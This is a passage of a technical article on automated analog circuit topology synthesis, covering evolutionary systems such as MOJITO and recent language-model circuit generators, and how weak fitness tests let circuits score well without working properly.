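Their published total is 152 years, ten times as long. Layout probably explains the extra factor of ten. They say that including a layout's stray effects might make each simulation ten times slower, and that layout is the only difficulty of a free topology that the estimate takes into account. A search through a billion designs would also explain the difference, and they consider that number reasonable for a hard problem.

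| Designs examined | Without layout effects | With layout effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15 years | 152 years |
| 1 billion | 152 years | 1,520 years |
| 10 billion | 1,520 years | 15,200 years |

Even 15 years is far too long for a product. But the estimate includes all 80 simulations for every candidate, even those that obviously don't work. A program could simulate each design once under nominal conditions and run the other 79 simulations only on those that pass. The first round would take 69 days. If 1 percent passed, the remaining simulations would take another 55 days, bringing the total to about four months without layout effects. The saving would shrink as the population improved and more candidates passed.

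In another respect the estimate is too low, because ten random samples are few, as McConaghy and Gielen acknowledge. If one in ten manufactured copies of a circuit fails, the circuit still has a 35 percent chance of passing ten independent samples. An evolutionary search tries so many circuits that many unreliable ones would pass.

The Stanford group had counted on faster computers to make industrial problems manageable. If computing speed doubled every 18 months and nothing else changed, 152 years of computing would shrink to a month in about 16 years. McConaghy and Gielen reply that the problem also gets harder, because smaller transistors make more physical effects important. One such effect is noise that travels through the silicon. Simulating it took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 processor-minutes instead of one processor-minute. Making up for that factor of 120 would use about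 ten of the 16 years.

Known topologies can also stop working as transistors shrink. Supply voltages fall faster than the voltages at which transistors turn on, and eventually the supply is too low for a cascode, which stacks one transistor on another to increase gain. The alternatives use more power, or need extra stages that make the amplifier slower and more likely to oscillate. This weakens the case for relying only on known topologies.

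McConaghy and Gielen still thought that better algorithms could make evolution fast enough, and one of their suggestions was to use building blocks and other knowledge specific to analog circuits.

### A library of about thirty blocks

Two years later, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*, introduced MOJITO, an evolutionary system that can only combine circuit blocks chosen by experts. McConaghy's patent describes the library in detail. It has about 30 blocks of three types:

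- An atomic block is a single component, such as a transistor, resistor or capacitor.
- A compound block connects smaller blocks in a fixed way.
- A flexible block offers a choice, such as a simple, a cascode or a low-power current mirror.

A complete op amp is a flexible block that can have one or two stages. The two-stage version is a compound block that contains a first stage, a second stage and a feedback capacitor. Each stage is made of smaller blocks, down to individual transistors.

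Some choices determine others. If the input transistors are PMOS and the load connects to the positive supply, the amplifier needs a "folded" arrangement, in which the signal current turns back toward the supply it came from. If the load connects to ground, a straight stack works. NMOS transistors have the opposite polarity, so the rule is reversed for NMOS inputs. The program applies the rule automatically, so evolution never tries combinations that could not work.

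To count the topologies, one adds the alternatives in a flexible block and multiplies the possibilities in a compound block. For example, three choices of current mirror and two of level shifter give six combinations. Linked choices count only once, so a simple mirror, whose two transistors are either both NMOS or both PMOS, has two versions rather than four.

MOJITO's library allows 3,528 topologies, whereas earlier systems that chose among known op amps had offered 24 and 64. Adding another family of amplifiers increased the total to 101,904, and *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) reports a search of this larger space.

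They describe the resulting circuits as "trustworthy by construction", which is a little too strong. Engineers have fabricated the blocks many times, but they are unlikely to have fabricated 100,000 combinations of them. A familiar topology can also have badly chosen dimensions. Two good stages with too small a capacitor between them may oscillate under feedback. The library does not prevent this, so MOJITO needs a phase margin test just as an open-ended search does.

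### Giving complicated amplifiers a chance

The search remained difficult even with restricted topologies. At first the program chose between one and two stages with equal probability. If there are 50 possible first stages and 60 possible second stages, the library contains 50 one-stage amplifiers and 3,000 two-stage ones, so an even choice makes each one-stage topology 60 times as likely to appear as each two-stage topology. McConaghy corrected this by weighting each option by the number of topologies it could produce.

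Most of the complicated amplifiers still died out within a few generations. They have more dimensions to set, so a random version usually performs much worse than a random simple amplifier and takes longer to improve. MOJITO therefore adjusts each new amplifier's dimensions before it competes. It first checks the transistors' operating regions with quick calculations, trying about 1,000 to 3,000 sets of dimensions. It then repeats the check in SPICE with another 100 to 300, and tries 300 to 1,000 more to meet the performance requirements. The whole process usually took less than ten minutes on one computer.

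MOJITO also groups candidates by age, so that new amplifiers don't immediately face ones that evolution has been improving for a hundred generations.

A third difficulty, which Trefzer's twelve-objective amplifier runs probably also faced, was that with five objectives nearly every candidate was on the first Pareto front. The crowding distance then favored amplifiers that were excellent in one or two respects and terrible in the rest. McConaghy replaced crowding distance with average rank. An amplifier that comes third in all five objectives has an average rank of 3, while one that comes first in one and hundredth in the other four averages about 80. Average rank gives a one-place gain the same weight in every objective.

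### What MOJITO measured

The experiments in the patent used a 1.8-volt supply, a 1-picofarad load and transistors from a 0.18-micrometer process. A candidate had to meet every requirement in the second column. In the larger experiment, evolution also selected for better values of the five properties marked in the third column.

| Property | Requirement | Further improvement rewarded |
|---|---|---|
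| Phase margin | over 65° | no |
| Gain | at least 30 dB | yes |
| Gain-bandwidth product | at least 1 GHz | yes |
| Power | at most 100 mW | yes |
| Dynamic range | over 0.1 V | yes |
| Slew rate | at least 1 V per microsecond | yes |
| Transistor operating regions | dozens of limits | no |

An amplifier that meets all the requirements always ranks above one that doesn't, so extra gain can't make up for a phase margin of 40 degrees the way it could make up for a bad offset in the 96-decibel amplifier's score. The operating-region limits also restore one benefit of a known topology, because each transistor in a MOJITO block has a defined purpose.

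The list omits noise, offset, distortion and power supply rejection, as well as tests at other temperatures, supply voltages or loads. A circuit made of trusted blocks is more likely to do well on these than a random arrangement of transistors, but the patent gives no measurements showing how much more likely.

A first set of runs checked whether MOJITO could find answers engineers already knew. On a 1.8-volt supply, only NMOS input transistors can work with the inputs at 1.5 volts, and only PMOS transistors can work at 0.3 volts. MOJITO returned the right type in both cases. At 0.9 volts, where either type can work, it returned NMOS. Each run took about five days on one processor core.

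The larger experiment took 12 hours on 30 cores and returned 1,576 sized amplifiers, none better than another in all five objectives. They had only 15 different topologies, which McConaghy finds reassuring because many engineers believe that a couple of dozen op amp topologies serve most purposes.

The five objectives may also have shortened the list. One option in the library adds resistance below a transistor, which typically makes an amplifier more linear but lowers its gain. The score rewarded gain and did not include distortion, so an amplifier with this option would often lose to one without it. An experiment that also scored distortion, noise and offset might have kept more topologies. The patent describes only one run with five objectives, so chance could also have affected the list's length.

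McConaghy used the 1,576 amplifiers to build a decision tree that leads from a list of specifications to a topology. The tree splits first on how much gain the amplifier needs. Low gain leads to one stage, high gain to two, and very high gain on a limited power budget to two stages with many cascodes. Another analysis ranked the design choices by their effect on the gain-bandwidth product and found that the number of stages had the largest effect. Both results match what engineers already teach. A company could repeat the run for each new manufacturing process and then look up designs in the results.

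### How much computing the library saves

The 12-hour run provides a check on parts of the 2005 estimate. It had a limit of 180,000 candidates, about 550 times fewer than the 100 million McConaghy and Gielen had assumed for an open-ended search. The run took 360 core-hours in total, or about 7 seconds per candidate, including the preliminary sizing. The cores ran at 2.5 gigahertz, so the same work would have taken about 18 seconds at 1 gigahertz. The assumption of one minute per simulation was therefore reasonable for a longer list of measurements.

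If every candidate had needed 80 simulations instead of one, the run would have taken roughly 40 days on the same 30 cores. That is slow but practical, unlike 15 years on 1,000 computers. Most of the difference comes from having fewer candidates, which was possible because evolution did not have to reinvent current mirrors and input pairs.

A later version, MOJITO-R, added manufacturing variation. According to *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits*, MOJITO-R searches at several levels of difficulty at once, with more corners at the harder levels. This resembles testing only the promising candidates in full. The score also included chip area and yield, the proportion of manufactured chips that would meet the specifications. One run returned 78,643 amplifiers with different trade-offs.

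### What the library excludes

The patent lists two things that MOJITO gives up compared with earlier methods, the first of which is the ability to design circuits with new functions. Koza's system could move from amplifiers to filters or temperature sensors with little more than a new fitness test. MOJITO needs a library of suitable blocks for each kind of circuit, so it can design only circuits that engineers already know how to build. No arrangement of op amp blocks would have produced JPL's gate that changes from NOR to NAND with the supply voltage.

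The second loss is new structures for familiar functions. If the best op amp for some purpose needs a kind of current mirror that is not in the library, MOJITO will never find it. Some of the strange circuits that engineers distrust may be good. Aggarwal's program, which could connect components in any way, found two oscillators missing from the published catalogues, and both worked in SPICE.

McConaghy and colleagues tried a compromise in another version, which starts from the library but can go beyond it. It records each departure and keeps an unfamiliar structure only if it improves performance, so an engineer can find the new part of the circuit and examine it. But only measured performance counts, so a new structure could again score well while behaving badly in some way the program doesn't measure. The record makes such failures easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

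### The case for starting from single transistors

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues disagree. They think that ready-made blocks limit novelty, and that the search for new topologies has become urgent because ordinary transistors are approaching their minimum size. Their genetic algorithm, published from Lisbon in 2024, connects individual transistors and resistors. It may also use a small bias circuit that the researchers supply to make current sources easier to build.

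The search simulates every candidate in ngspice and scores its gain, distortion, number of components, total transistor area, input current and power. It leaves out random samples of manufacturing variation and the effects of layout because it was already slow. Every extra component slows the simulation, and in one run the best circuit grew to 37 components before the algorithm reduced it to ten.

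Their first example, an amplifier with a target gain of 32 decibels, used a very simple transistor model. They reported the circuit's bandwidth, but it did not count toward the score. For the second, they used a more realistic model and asked for a gain-bandwidth product of at least 30 megahertz. The resulting circuit reached 70 megahertz with a gain of 102 in a commercial simulator, for a standard 130-nanometer process. The goals they describe don't include phase margin, noise or temperature, and they don't discuss how the finished circuits perform in these respects. It is unknown whether either amplifier would stay stable under strong feedback.

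The first amplifier does not seem to use long, narrow transistors. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues fixed every transistor's length at 10 micrometers, and the transistors in the final circuit have a total area of 0.017 square millimeters. Their combined width is therefore about 1,700 micrometers, so on average they must be much wider than they are long.

In reviewing earlier work, they also describe what looks like a failure on an unscored property. In 2008, another group published an evolved circuit as a low-pass filter. It had the desired gain of 20 decibels and upper cutoff of 30 kilohertz, but it also blocked low frequencies, which makes it a band-pass filter. If the fitness function checked only those two numbers, a band-pass filter could score as well as a low-pass one.

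### Language models that generate circuits

Many newer topology generators are language models, which produce a circuit as text. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) surveys them. AnalogCoder, for example, writes Python code that converts into a SPICE netlist, and AnalogGenie is intended to discover new topologies. Several of these projects evaluate the topology before anyone has chosen component sizes, and some of their tests are much less strict than the fitness functions of the 1990s.

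One experiment in *EXPLORE* (2026) guided AnalogGenie's output with a reward based on whether the circuit was legal and how many devices it contained. A circuit was illegal if a transistor had an unconnected terminal or if the power supply was short-circuited. With the same budget of 10,000 circuits, the guided version produced far fewer illegal circuits than AnalogGenie alone. Its circuits also tended to contain more devices, although the reward was meant to discourage unnecessary complexity.

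This reward did not use simulation, so it did not measure gain, offset, speed or stability. A circuit could satisfy both rules and do nothing if every transistor had its gate tied to its source, because a transistor connected this way is normally off.

*AnalogToBi* (2026) acknowledges the same limit, describing the current goal of this kind of research as generating valid circuits "without evaluating their operational behavior". Of its circuits, 95.6 percent were of the requested type. It reports AC and transient simulations only in case studies, all at one supply voltage (3.3 volts) and one load (100 picofarads). Few reports of failures on unscored behavior would be weak evidence that such failures are rare in these systems, because most of their circuits are never simulated.

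*AaLLM* (2026) does use SPICE to test its op amp topologies. A topology passes if its connections are valid, the simulator finds a solution and the gain in decibels is positive. All 1,200 samples passed, 50 for each of 24 sets of specifications. But a positive gain in decibels only means that the output is larger than the input. Of the two voltage followers described earlier, the correct one would fail this test because its gain is just below 0 decibels, and the unstable one with its inputs swapped would pass. *AaLLM* tests op amps rather than followers, but the example shows that a positive gain is not evidence of stability. The perfect score also doesn't cover the component sizes, which the system chooses in a separate step.

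*SAFTAC* (2026) checks the connections first and then sizes the circuit with repeated SPICE simulations. Its example specifications are gain, bandwidth, phase margin and power, the same four that GENOM's experiments measured. The examples do not include noise, distortion or temperature.

These tests sit at different points between checking a drawing and checking a working circuit:

| System | Test of the topology | Use of simulation |
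|---|---|---|
| *EXPLORE* with AnalogGenie | Legal connections, number of devices | None in the reward |
| *AnalogToBi* | Valid circuit of the requested type | Case studies only |
| *AaLLM* | Valid connections, gain above 0 dB | Convergence and gain, before sizing |
| *SAFTAC* | Correct syntax, ports and connections | Target specifications, during sizing |

*LOADBench* (2026) returns to the idea of trusted topologies by comparing generated op amps with more than 100 accepted designs. It counts a match only if the devices and their connections correspond exactly, and it uses no simulation. The benchmark can show that a generator can reproduce standard amplifiers, which is useful when the alternative is a legal circuit that does nothing. But it gives no credit for a new amplifier that works. It also ignores component sizes, so a standard amplifier counts as a match even if its dimensions would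 make it oscillate.
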